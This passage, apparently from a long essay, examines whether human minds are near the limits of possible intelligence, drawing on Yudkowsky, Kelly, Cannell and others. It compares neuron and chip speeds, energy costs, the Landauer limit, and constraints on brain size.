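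The challenge still has some force for designed minds. If natural selection produced a compromise because of some general fact about thinking, a designer may have to accept the same compromise. For each human limitation, we can therefore ask whether its cause would also affect a machine.

| Human limitation | Likely reason | Would a machine face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the brain at birth | Birth canal; mother's supply of food | No, although hardware has its own costs |
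| Short period of brain growth | Danger of a long childhood | No |
| Poor arithmetic | Hunter-gatherers had little use for large numbers | No |
| Easily distracted | Need to watch for predators and enemies | In part, if it has limited attention to divide |
| Need for sleep | Poorly understood | Unknown |

Being distractible is still useful now that the predators are gone, because any mind that can't examine everything at once has to divide its effort between its current task and watching for surprises. A designer could choose a different balance for each job, but couldn't remove the tradeoff.

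New minds therefore meet the optimality challenge more easily than altered brains do, but they are much harder to make. Bostrom and Sandberg think people can sometimes improve on nature without being better engineers than evolution, because fitting new wheels to a car is much easier than building one from scratch. That reasoning doesn't help someone designing a new mind, who has to build the whole car. Yudkowsky accepted that humans have an advantage here and called them "proven software". He thought evolution had probably put more work into the simpler levels of the mind than a programming team of reasonable size could. The optimality challenge gives little reason to think that better minds are impossible, but the evolutionary history behind it is a good reason to expect them to be hard to build.

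### How well made is the brain?

Yudkowsky conceded that the adaptationists usually win. He compared the mind's odd-looking features to the spandrels of San Marco, the triangular spaces between the arches of the basilica in Venice, which the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had made a symbol of features that arise as by-products. The spandrels may not be there for decoration, Yudkowsky wrote, but "they are still holding the roof up". He later moved away from the paper's approach. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalled that in 2002 he was still looking to the human brain for inspiration, although he believed he was avoiding human-like designs. His concession still has independent support from biologists' measurements of how close some parts of nervous systems come to the best possible arrangement.

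One measure of a nervous system's efficiency is the length of its nerve fibre, which takes up space and uses energy. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 11 main clusters of neurons along its body, which could be arranged in 39,916,800 different orders. In *Component Placement Optimization in the Brain*, Christopher Cherniak (1994) calculated how much fibre each order would need and found that the worm's actual order needs the least.

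The result changes when researchers look at individual neurons. In *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections in Neural Systems* (2006), Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag used a computer to search for better layouts. They found that moving the worm's neurons could shorten its wiring by 48 per cent, and that moving 95 areas of the macaque monkey's cortex could shorten the wiring between them by 32 per cent. But the long connections that made these savings possible are also useful, because signals had to pass through more intermediate points when the researchers replaced them with the shortest possible ones. A feature that seems wasteful by one measure can therefore improve performance on another, as adaptationists would expect.

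A neuron in the eye has a limited range of responses, and it conveys the most information if it uses every part of that range equally often. It should therefore be most sensitive to the most common levels of contrast. Simon Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, measured contrasts in natural scenes, calculated the ideal response curve and found that it closely matched recordings from neurons in the fly's eye. In *What Does the Retina Know about Natural Scenes?*, Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich (1992) calculated how the vertebrate retina should remove repetition from an image without amplifying noise. Their predictions agreed well with measurements of how people see contrast at different light levels.

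These results are impressive, but they concern old brain circuits with narrow functions. They fit Yudkowsky's expectation that the brain would have an "intimidatingly huge number of simple functional optimizations" and weaknesses in the higher levels of its design. Nobody has made a comparable calculation for deliberate reasoning, because nobody can specify the ideal to compare it with. The nearest equivalent is the claim that human biases make good use of limited mental resources. The measurements make it risky to assume that a brain circuit is badly designed, but we can't infer from them how close a person planning an experiment is to the best possible planner.

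Another defence of evolved design comes from Bennett (2024), who uses a mathematical model of learning to conclude that organisms adapt more efficiently than AI programs because of where control lies within them. An organism's cells and tissues adjust themselves, while an AI program runs on fixed layers of hardware and software and can adapt only near the top. This is an advantage over typical computers, but it isn't a limit on designed minds in general, since an engineer could build hardware whose lower layers also adapt.

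### A limit at the human level would be a coincidence

The arguments so far are about whether natural selection has already found the best design. Yudkowsky also responds to the suspicion that no mind of any kind could be much better than a human one.

If intelligence increases gradually in a line of animals, at some point a species becomes just clever enough to build up culture quickly, and soon afterwards some of its members start to wonder about the limits of intelligence. Humans are, as far as anyone knows, the first species on Earth to reach that point. We would therefore expect to be near the minimum intelligence needed for science, wherever the maximum is. If there is a limit that applies to all minds, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to fall at the same level.

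Yudkowsky adds that even if human intelligence had stopped increasing long ago, that would suggest a limit on what evolution can do with neurons. A programmer working with transistors uses a different method and different materials, so Yudkowsky finds it hard to believe that both would reach the same limit. He grants that a general limit at the present human level is "conceptually possible", but says there is no evidence for one.

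The argument is strong for readers who begin with a wide range of possible limits, and weaker for those who already have reasons to think that the range is narrow. If the minimum ability needed for science is given a score of 1, and the limit could be anywhere between 1 and 1,000, with every doubling equally likely, the chance that the limit falls within 10 per cent of the minimum is about 1.4 per cent. If the limit could be no higher than 2, the chance is about 14 per cent. The argument also does not show how far away the limit is, or how quickly improvement becomes harder as ability approaches it.

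The argument also assumes that the minimum and the limit have unrelated causes, which isn't always true. In the theory of computation, a machine that passes a fairly low threshold can compute anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, so the threshold is also the limit. If human thought is general in a similar way, humans may be able to solve, in principle, any problem that another mind could. Another mind could still have very large advantages in practice, because two computers that can compute the same things can differ a billionfold in speed.

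Yudkowsky also argues that AI would not stay at the human level for long, because every route to improvement would have to be blocked at exactly that point. This conclusion needs more support. A system that learns by imitating people could slow down near the human level because its examples come from people. Systems that learn in other ways need not slow down there. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, took three days to surpass the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. But Go has clear rules and an automatic way to tell who won, and most human activities lack both.

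### Must every gain have a cost elsewhere?

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) rejects the assumption, implied by talk of a minimum and a maximum, that intelligence can be measured on one scale. In his view, intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, so species can't be ranked by it and "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things.

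Kelly's other main claim is that every design involves tradeoffs, so a mind built to do everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He observes that machines as a group can outdo people at any physical task, but that no single machine can outdo an average person at all of them. He also asks why people assume that the limit of intelligence is far above them: "Why can't we be at the maximum?" That question is hard to reconcile with his first claim, because a mixture of abilities with no common scale has no single maximum. A better reading of his argument is that humans may already have a good balance of abilities, in which nobody can improve one without making another worse.

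The neuroscientist Erik Hoel supported this with the "no free lunch" principle, named after a theorem that no search or learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, every method of guessing the last digit of a string of three 0s and 1s from the first two is right half the time across all eight possible strings. But if most strings in the real world are repetitive, a method that predicts repetition will do better. The theorem gives equal weight to worlds with no patterns, so it doesn't rule out one mind being better than another at every problem that actually comes up.

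In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel, the blogger Kaura accepts that tradeoffs exist but argues that many of the known ones are specific to animals. For example, smaller neurons could be packed more tightly, which would help a brain process information, but cortical neurons are already near the size at which random chemical events make them misfire. Human brains also evolved in groups where being likeable and letting others do the thinking could be an advantage. A machine has none of these problems, although it will have others. It might also be able to switch between ways of thinking, so that a tradeoff between memory and creativity, for example, would apply only while it was using one of them.

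Kaura also points out that mental abilities tend to go together in people. Someone with a good vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at puzzles, which we would not expect if strengthening one ability always weakened another. This is weaker evidence against trade-offs than it seems, because abilities could compete for resources within each brain while some people have more resources overall. In 1986 the ecologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained a similar pattern in animals by comparing it to household spending. Families with expensive houses often have expensive cars too, because some families are richer, even though each family has to choose how to spend its money. The comparison also suggests that a machine could overcome this limit by having more resources.

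Some limits apply to every mind, but they don't show that human cognition is near the top. One reader of Kaura's post pointed out that sorting a list of a million items by comparing them takes a minimum of nearly 20 million steps. That is impossible to do in your head but takes a computer only moments. There is also a limit to how much anyone can learn from a fixed amount of noisy data.

The evidence since 2017 for Kelly's view of specialists is mixed. A single language model can now translate, summarize and write code better than the specialized programs of that time. Chess still supports his view, because a dedicated chess program plays far better than a language model does on its own. However, a generalist doesn't have to match a specialist that it can use as a tool.

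### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develop the idea that intelligence has no single scale. Like Sotala, they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in different environments. Since there is no correct way to list all possible goals or decide how much each should count, any overall score is arbitrary. Two equally reasonable scoring systems could rank the same pair of minds in opposite orders.

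Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that AI is likely to have "strange intelligence", which combines abilities far above the human level with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same subject. Their example is programs that label pictures, which may give a completely wrong label after changes too small for people to see. A 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see, although critics have taken the mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack intelligence.

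They accept that AI will surpass people at many things, and they don't claim that humans are at a limit. But they doubt that AI will surpass people at virtually everything, as Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires. They think people will probably keep some strengths as long as AI systems are built differently from brains.

The lack of a single scale of intelligence doesn't imply that humans and AI will each remain better at some tasks, though that is a reasonable prediction. If one mind is better than another at every task, it comes out ahead however we weigh the tasks, roughly as a healthy adult does against a two-year-old. The lack of a scale makes two minds hard to rank only when each is better at something, and whether that will always be true of humans and AI depends on what people manage to build. Any remaining human strengths may also matter little, just as the inability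 of aircraft to land on a twig like a sparrow has not held back air travel.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI has the other abilities that tend to accompany such a score in people, and that an absurd mistake doesn't show that it lacks them. So if a machine is faster than a person or remembers more, we can't assume that it is also better in other ways.

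## Speed of thought and what it costs in energy

Speed is the easiest of the claimed advantages to quantify. A neuron can sustain at most a few hundred firings a second, while a computer chip runs through billions of cycles a second. Those figures are undisputed, but people disagree about how much of the gap would remain in a machine that did everything a brain does, and about how much electricity that machine would need.

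### Slow parts and the hundred-step rule

Published ratios of processor speed to neuron firing rate differ because writers choose different peak rates. Yudkowsky used 200 spikes a second in 2002. Bostrom, in a passage reproduced by AI Impacts, compares the same firing rate with a processor running at two billion cycles a second, which gives a factor of ten million. Other writers use a peak of up to 1,000 spikes a second and get a factor nearer one million. Neurons seldom fire at these rates, and a typical cortical neuron fires only a few times a second.

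Chips could be faster still. Sandberg notes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that a single semiconductor device can switch in about a trillionth of a second. A processor's clock ticks more slowly because a signal has to pass through a chain of switches during each tick. Sandberg estimates that machines built from ordinary molecules could make at most about 10^15 changes a second, because the energy involved in faster changes would break chemical bonds. By his estimate, current computers are about 100,000 times slower than this limit.

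Neurons are slow, which limits how a brain can work. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues noted in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (1987) that people can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so the whole task must take no more than about a hundred sequential steps. This limit became known as the hundred-step rule. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps and handled a much narrower range of cases. The rule implies that the brain gets its power from doing an enormous amount at each step.

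One objection, from a University of Hong Kong web page, is that the number of steps depends on what counts as a step. Pressing "print", for example, is one step for the user but thousands for the computer. Another is that traditional AI programs don't have to work one operation at a time either. Both points are fair, but they barely weaken the rule as a claim about brains, because a step in the brain is one round of neurons receiving signals and responding, and biology fixes how long that takes. The rule doesn't specify how much a brain can do in each round.

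Some tasks are well suited to many processors working in parallel. Sandberg's example is adding up a list of numbers. If each pair of numbers has its own processor, all the pairs can be added at once, then all the pairs of results, and so on until one total remains. A million numbers take only 20 rounds. Other tasks can't be divided this way. To predict the paths of three bodies that attract each other, a computer generally has to work out each position from the one before, so extra processors can't reduce the number of steps in the chain. A billion such steps take one second at a billion steps a second, but nearly four months at a hundred steps a second.

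### Fast simple thoughts

Yudkowsky called the computer's advantage "massive serialism", a term that covers more than the ratio of clock speeds. Every process in a brain runs on neurons with the same top speed, which limits how fast even a trivial thought can be. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers requires only 64 one-digit products and some addition, but it takes most people several minutes with a pencil because nearly all of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses don't help with a short chain of simple steps.

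A fast processor can do the work of many slow ones by taking their jobs in turn, but many slow neurons can't combine to run through one chain of dependent steps quickly. Suppose a machine carries out a trillion operations a second. If recognising a scene takes ten trillion operations and checking a column of figures takes a million, the machine will need ten seconds for the scene, much longer than a person would, and a millionth of a second for the figures.

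Yudkowsky thought an AI might have a similarly uneven profile. He believed the brain had far more raw computing power than any machine of 2002, so an AI would have to "burn" much of its serial speed to imitate the brain's parallelism. Its routine, uncreative thinking could still be orders of magnitude faster than its most demanding thinking. He added that the whole mind might run faster than a human one with enough hardware or good enough software.

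Language models already do something like this in a limited way. They write in tokens, pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, and a standard model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for an obvious word as for a difficult one. Engineers can speed up the obvious words by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks all at once. In 2023 Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias reported that this made a model two to three times faster without changing its output. The gain can be much larger when a model writes a program and runs it, because the routine steps run at the processor's full speed, but the model is then using a tool, as a person with a computer can.

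### Ten thousand times human speed

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the comparison to human-style thinking as a whole. Their figure comes from two divisions:

- A transistor can switch about 10^9 times a second and a fast neuron fires about 100 times, so 10^9 ÷ 100 = 10^7 switches fit into the time of one spike.
- If it takes 1,000 switches, one after another, to do the work of one spike, the machine is still 10^7 ÷ 1,000 = 10^4, or 10,000, times faster.

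Critics of the book objected that switching rates don't show how fast a whole thought would run. A single transistor does very little. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains thousands of logic gates, each made of several transistors, and a neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses. On this view, matching one spike would take far more than 1,000 transistor switches.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that the 1,000 refers to switches in sequence, and many transistors can switch at once. In its example, hundreds of transistors represent the state of one neuron and change a thousand times in a row, as if the spike went through 999 interactions on its way, each affecting the next. This covers only how a spike is passed on. Nobody has established how many steps it takes to determine whether a neuron fires, but the supplement says it would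 be surprising if the number were well over a thousand in sequence.

A multiplier has many transistors, but its gates mostly work in parallel, so the result is ready after a few clock cycles. Adding 7,000 inputs in pairs takes only 13 rounds if all the additions in a round happen at once. Unless a neuron does something much more complicated than weighing and adding its inputs, 1,000 steps seems generous.

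The calculation also assumes that every neuron and synapse has its own circuits, and no existing machine comes close. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Giving each of 100 trillion synapses just one transistor would take 1,250 such chips, and a synapse would need many more than one. The signals would also have to travel between chips. The supplement's claim that the hardware "already exists" is true of fast transistors, but nobody has assembled them into such a machine.

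Existing systems reuse the same circuits for different parts of a model, so they spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory. For example, a language model with 40 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in one byte, takes up 40 gigabytes. An H100 chip has to read all of it to produce one token for one user. The chip can read 3.35 terabytes a second, so each token takes about 12 milliseconds and the model can't exceed 84 tokens a second. The chip's clock ticks about 20 million times in those 12 milliseconds. Although the chip's parts are millions of times faster than neurons, the model produces tokens about as often as a fast neuron fires.

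Engineers can make the model faster by splitting it across chips or keeping the numbers closer to the circuits that use them. Even so, the figure of 10,000 is a reasonable estimate of what fast transistors allow, but a poor predictor of how fast today's kind of machine will think.

### Paying for speed with power

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on the forum LessWrong, argued in his 2022 essay *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is slow because this saves energy. He wanted to know what would happen after someone built a human-level AI. If the brain uses a million times more energy than it has to, hardware could keep improving for decades after that, or make the same gains much sooner if AIs did the research. If the brain is already near the practical limits, there is little left to gain, and any runaway improvement should be slower.

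Each operation uses some energy, so a machine that does a thousand times as many operations a second needs at least a thousand times the power. Real chips usually need even more, because switching faster requires a higher voltage and the energy per switch rises with the square of the voltage. Nerve signals use about 0.07 volts and chips about 1 volt, so a switch with the same electrical capacitance uses about 200 times as much energy on a chip. Cannell estimates that electronic circuits running at the brain's low voltages could still switch about a thousand times faster than neurons.

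With a fixed supply of power, a designer can build a large memory that works slowly or a small one that works quickly. Cannell thinks the large, slow memory is better for a mind that learns, because such a mind has to store its experiences. He estimates both the information a person takes in over a lifetime and the storage capacity of the brain's synapses at about 10^15 bits, and doubts that the match is a coincidence.

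He then estimates the power needed by an artificial brain that, like the real one, stores information and computes in the same place. He assumes the brain uses 10 watts, although the usual figure is closer to 20. The table's row for 10,000 times brain speed applies his rule to Yudkowsky and Soares's figure.

| Speed compared with a brain | Power | Heat per square metre of surface, if brain-sized | Time to do a year's thinking |
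|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 watts | 1 kilowatt | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 10 kilowatts | 1 megawatt | 9 hours |
| 10,000 | 100 kilowatts | 10 megawatts | 53 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 10 megawatts | 1 gigawatt | 32 seconds |

Cannell says the fastest of these machines would be hotter than the surface of the sun. His formula assumes that an object loses heat only by radiating it. By the same formula, a chip giving off a megawatt per square metre, roughly what AI chips do now, would reach about 1,800°C. Real chips stay below about 100°C because air or liquid carries the heat away. When critics brought up cooling, Cannell replied that halving a brain's radius cuts its surface to a quarter but reduces the heat it produces by half at most. That is a good argument against making a brain much smaller, but a designer can make the machine larger, although this lengthens signal delays.

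The energy used per thought is the same in every row of the table. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the 100-kilowatt machine would cost $10 an hour to run and would do more than a year's thinking in that hour, so the electricity for an hour of human-equivalent thought would cost a tenth of a cent. An animal that has to find its own food can't use 100 kilowatts, but a company can easily buy that much power. Cannell's explanation of why brains are slow is therefore also a reason to expect machines to be faster.

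Nobody has built Cannell's ideal hardware at the scale of a brain. For ordinary chips with separate memory, he estimates that reading a brain-sized network once would use almost 3,000 joules. Reading it a hundred times a second, which would match the brain's speed, would take 300 kilowatts. Running the same design 10,000 times faster would take 3 gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. Many copies running at once could share the energy used for each reading, but no single copy would think faster. Cannell's estimates for a 10,000-fold speedup therefore range from 100 kilowatts to 3 gigawatts, depending on how closely the hardware combines memory with computing.

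### How near is the brain to the physical limit?

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information has an unavoidable cost in energy. Erasing one bit must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that minimum, ten watts would erase about 3 × 10²¹ bits a second.

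Cannell estimates that the brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses, each handling a signal about once every two seconds, for a total of 10^14 signals a second. By these figures, each signal uses about 30 million times the minimum energy for erasing a bit, which makes the brain look extremely wasteful. Yudkowsky similarly argued that the brain's computation was about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, because neurons must pump thousands of ions across their membranes before they can fire again.

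Cannell objects that a synapse does much more than erase one bit. He says it multiplies the incoming signal by the strength of the connection, using a stream of charged particles. Random variation in a stream of N particles is about √N, so distinguishing 256 levels, or 8 bits, takes about 256² particles, which he rounds up to 100,000. Each particle needs somewhat more energy than the Landauer minimum to cross reliably enough to be useful. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second require about 0.1 to 1 watt. He estimates a similar amount for sending signals along the brain's wiring. The total is within about a factor of ten of what he thinks the brain uses, though the gap is somewhat larger at the low end.

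Cannell's result depends heavily on the precision he assumes. By the same square-root rule, a synapse with 5 bits of precision, close to the average that some researchers have measured, needs about 1,000 particles, 64 times fewer than one with 8 bits. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits but argues that the most precise ones use most of the energy. This could be true, but it makes the estimate depend on a small group of synapses whose precision is uncertain.

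*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by a blogger using the name DaemonicSigil, rejects the conclusion. One common criticism is that Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but not for moving it. Ordinary wires lose energy, as nerve fibres do, but superconducting wires can avoid most of the loss. Cannell considers them impractical for this purpose. He may be right, but that is a judgement about engineering, and a thermodynamic limit would apply to superconductors too.

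The limit also doesn't apply to a "reversible" computer, which never erases anything. It keeps enough information to run each step backwards, and could in principle use less energy per operation than Landauer's minimum. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), interview notes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Wolpert says that contemporary statistical physicists regard reversible computing as a non-starter. Cannell excludes reversible and quantum computing from his claim, which compares the brain only with conventional machines.

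Other physicists told Open Philanthropy that they doubted the brain is near the limit. *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) records Riedel's view that this is very unlikely. He mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. Jared Kaplan, another interviewee, said that Landauer's principle gives only a loose upper bound on how much the brain computes. He compared it to using the world's population as an upper bound on fraudulent votes in an American election. He still found the bound useful against people who say that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

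*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* restates the essay's claim more modestly. In this version, the brain is close to the best practical 10-watt computer, with a reasonable balance of size, speed and heat. The writer thought that DaemonicSigil's reply didn't engage with the technical detail and relied on exotic hardware instead. I expect the modest claim to hold up better than the original.

 

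Measurements of well-made circuits in the eye fit the claim that evolution has optimized the brain for energy efficiency, and Wolpert also presumes this because the brain uses so much energy. The stronger claim, that physics leaves almost no room for improvement, depends on excluding the technologies that would provide that improvement.

Even the modest claim concerns energy per operation, and a better method may need far fewer operations. Sandberg's example is the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. For a million data points, it reduces the work from about a trillion operations to about 20 million. Cannell thinks vision has little room for such gains, since the brain recognises objects in a few dozen steps. He leaves out the methods people learn for science or mathematics, and agrees that brains are probably inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying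 large numbers. He also concludes only that a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain "on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate", which is compatible with both thinking thousands of times faster than a person.

### How fast people and machines work now

Researchers can measure the speed of human behaviour instead of counting spikes. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024; published in *Neuron* in January 2025), Zheng and Meister estimate that it runs at about 10 bits a second. They count the different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, this includes which key a person presses but not how hard they press it.

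| Task | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second, at about 1 bit each | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorizing a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 18 |

Characters in English text carry only about one bit each because readers can often guess the next character. Zheng and Meister also collected some higher rates, including 39 bits a second for speech across 17 languages and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so "about 10" is a rough figure. All of these rates are far below the roughly 1.6 billion bits a second that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit.

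Zheng and Meister also consider apparent exceptions, such as an artist who draws detailed cityscapes after a helicopter flight. If he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in about 10,000 bits over a 45-minute flight, or only about 4 bits a second.

The estimate is useful for comparing how quickly people and machines deliver results, but it doesn't measure how much thinking goes into them. A chess player who spends 20 minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or 0.004 bits a second. That rate is thousands of times lower than a typist's, but it doesn't mean she thinks more slowly by the same factor.

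Language models write much faster than people do. In 2025 many commercial models produced between 50 and 200 tokens a second. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes about 75 words a second, while Zheng and Meister's advanced typist writes two. By their rule of one bit per character, the model produces about 375 bits a second. In May 2025 the chip company Cerebras reported more than 2,500 tokens a second for one of Meta's large models, over 900 times the typist's speed. Cerebras's chips are the size of a dinner plate and hold their working memory beside the processing circuits, which supports Cannell's view that moving data is the main obstacle.

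A model's speed advantage can shrink or disappear over a whole task, because it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems needed up to three days for some problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, an advanced version of Gemini solved five of that year's six problems within the contestants' time limit. At the world final of a university programming contest in September 2025, Gemini solved eight of the twelve problems in 45 minutes and two more within three hours, while the student teams had five hours. Gemini explored many solutions in parallel, so these times don't measure serial speed alone. Progress was rapid, but the lead over the best people was still far smaller than the gap in writing speed.

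Contests also leave out the waiting that slows most practical work. Sandberg points out that physical equipment responds slowly and that very fast sensors pick up little signal, because not much light or sound arrives in each instant. To a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one, a robot arm that takes one second to move would seem to take nearly three hours. The mind could plan its next experiment in that time, but it couldn't make a cell culture grow faster.

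## Brain size and the ability to add hardware

A mind can also gain from having more hardware. In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom puts the human brain at about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's but only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's. Size therefore seems to matter, but it can't be the only factor. A computer's owner can keep adding processors as long as money and electricity allow, while nobody can add a second cortex to a living brain. It is harder to say how much more intelligent the added processors would make a mind.

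### What stops a brain from growing

The brain's demand for energy is highest at the start of life, when it uses about 65 per cent of the body's energy at rest. That figure comes from *The Limits of Intelligence*, Douglas Fox's 2011 Scientific American article on whether physics would let evolution build a much better brain out of neurons. Communication accounts for 80 per cent of energy use in the human cortex, so a larger brain needs energy for longer wiring as well as for more cells.

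In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, each of which can connect to more of the others. These neurons are further apart, so they need longer axons, the fibres that carry signals from one neuron to the next. A signal takes longer to travel along a longer axon unless the axon is also thicker. But doubling the signal's speed requires an axon four times as wide, which uses four times the energy and fills sixteen times the space. (Less thickening is needed in axons with fatty insulation, where speed rises roughly in proportion to width.) Larger brains therefore have fewer and slower long connections, and wiring still takes up a larger share of their volume.

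The neuroscientist Mark Changizi thinks this explains why larger brains have more specialized areas. Neurons that exchange many signals sit close together, and relatively few long fibres connect the areas. In his view, a cow's brain has a more elaborate layout than a mouse's because it is bigger, and the layout doesn't make the cow any smarter.

Primates partly avoid this problem because most of their neurons hardly enlarge as the brain does, as Jon Kaas and colleagues at Vanderbilt University found in 2007. Doubling the mass of a primate brain roughly doubles the number of neurons, while in rodents it adds only 60 per cent. A rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, compared with 1.4 kilograms for a human. The usual estimate for humans is now 86 billion neurons, and a rodent with that many would need a brain of about 36 kilograms.

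Neurons can't shrink indefinitely. They produce electrical signals by opening ion channels, which are valves in the cell's outer membrane, and random heat can open a valve at the wrong time. A thick axon has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference, but in a very thin axon it can set off a false signal. Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest axons probably already fire about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would fire more than a hundred.

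Later work on birds suggests that this limit is less tight than it seemed in 2011. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that the brains of parrots and songbirds contain, on average, about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same weight. So primate brains don't pack neurons as densely as possible. But bird brains are small, with short connections, and nobody knows whether the same density would work in a brain weighing more than a kilogram.

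Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit like the speed of light, and expects diminishing returns instead. His noise calculation applies only to neurons. Scientific American warned that chips would face a similar problem at about 10 nanometres, where the presence or absence of a single boron atom would make a transistor unpredictable. Chipmakers have since adopted upright, fin-shaped transistors that need little or no boron in the channel that carries the current. Evolution cannot switch to a new design in this way. The biologist Gerhard Roth observes that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals all have the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, and infers that this way of using neurons may have little room left for improvement.

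### Birth and a long childhood

The best-known explanation for the limit on human brain size is the mother's pelvis. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn described an "obstetrical dilemma", in which large-brained babies need a wide birth canal but walking on two legs favours a narrow pelvis. A narrow pelvis supposedly helps because wider hips put the body's weight further from the supporting joint when one foot is off the ground, so the muscles at the side of the hip have to pull harder.

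Experiments have not found that people with wider hips use much more energy to move. Warrener, Lewton and colleagues (2015), in *A Wider Pelvis Does Not Increase Locomotor Cost in Humans*, compared the hip widths of American students with the energy they used and found no correlation. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, reply that a reanalysis of the same data shows a weak increase in energy use with hip width among the women. They add that the students were all recreational runners, a group that probably includes few people whose hips make running difficult.

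Gildee and Kramer (2026), in *Testing the limits*, used computer models of ten adults to test hips up to 40 per cent wider or narrower than normal, which no living person has. With wider hips, some muscles worked harder and others less, and total energy use stayed within the normal variation between people. That is a loose test, because an increase too small to stand out among ten people could still matter to selection over thousands of generations. In an earlier simulation that they cite, a 20 per cent change in width raised energy use by about 1 per cent.

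The size of the birth canal may be limited less by walking than by the need to support the organs above it. A larger canal gives them less support, and Grunstra and colleagues point to medical evidence that it increases the risk of prolapse and incontinence. In *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*, Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues (2026) report fossil evidence that supports this explanation. The parts of the pelvis that matter for birth are very similar in Neanderthal and modern women, while the parts that matter for walking differ. They conclude that the main conflict was between giving birth and supporting the pelvic floor, although they had only three adult Neanderthals to study.

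Other primates also have a tight fit at birth, and it isn't an absolute barrier. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, found that humans have the tightest fit among living apes, but that a squirrel monkey's head at birth is larger than the opening in its mother's pelvis. *Humans as inverted bats* describes a rival hypothesis, that birth happens when the mother can no longer supply enough energy to a growing fetus. If so, the mother's energy supply limits the newborn's brain size more than her pelvis does.

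The pelvis directly limits only the brain of the newborn, which is less than a third of its adult size. A species can evolve a larger adult brain if the brain keeps growing after birth. *Obstetrical Constraints and the Origin of Extended Postnatal Brain Maturation* describes birth at an earlier stage of development as one solution to this limit. The drawback is a longer childhood, during which adults have to feed and protect a child who can't yet do much in return.

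### Distance and heat

Signals take time to cross a large brain. Bostrom asks how big a mind could be if any part could send a signal to any other and get a reply within 10 milliseconds, which allows at most 5 milliseconds each way.

- The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second, so the brain can be at most 120 × 0.005 = 0.6 metres across. A sphere of that width has a volume of (4/3)π × 0.3³, or about 0.11 cubic metres.
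- For a machine that uses light, Bostrom gives 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres. That is a sphere about 1,050 kilometres across, slightly larger than the dwarf planet Ceres.

Bostrom's second figure implies that signals travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, roughly their speed in glass fibre. At full light speed, the volume would be about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres.

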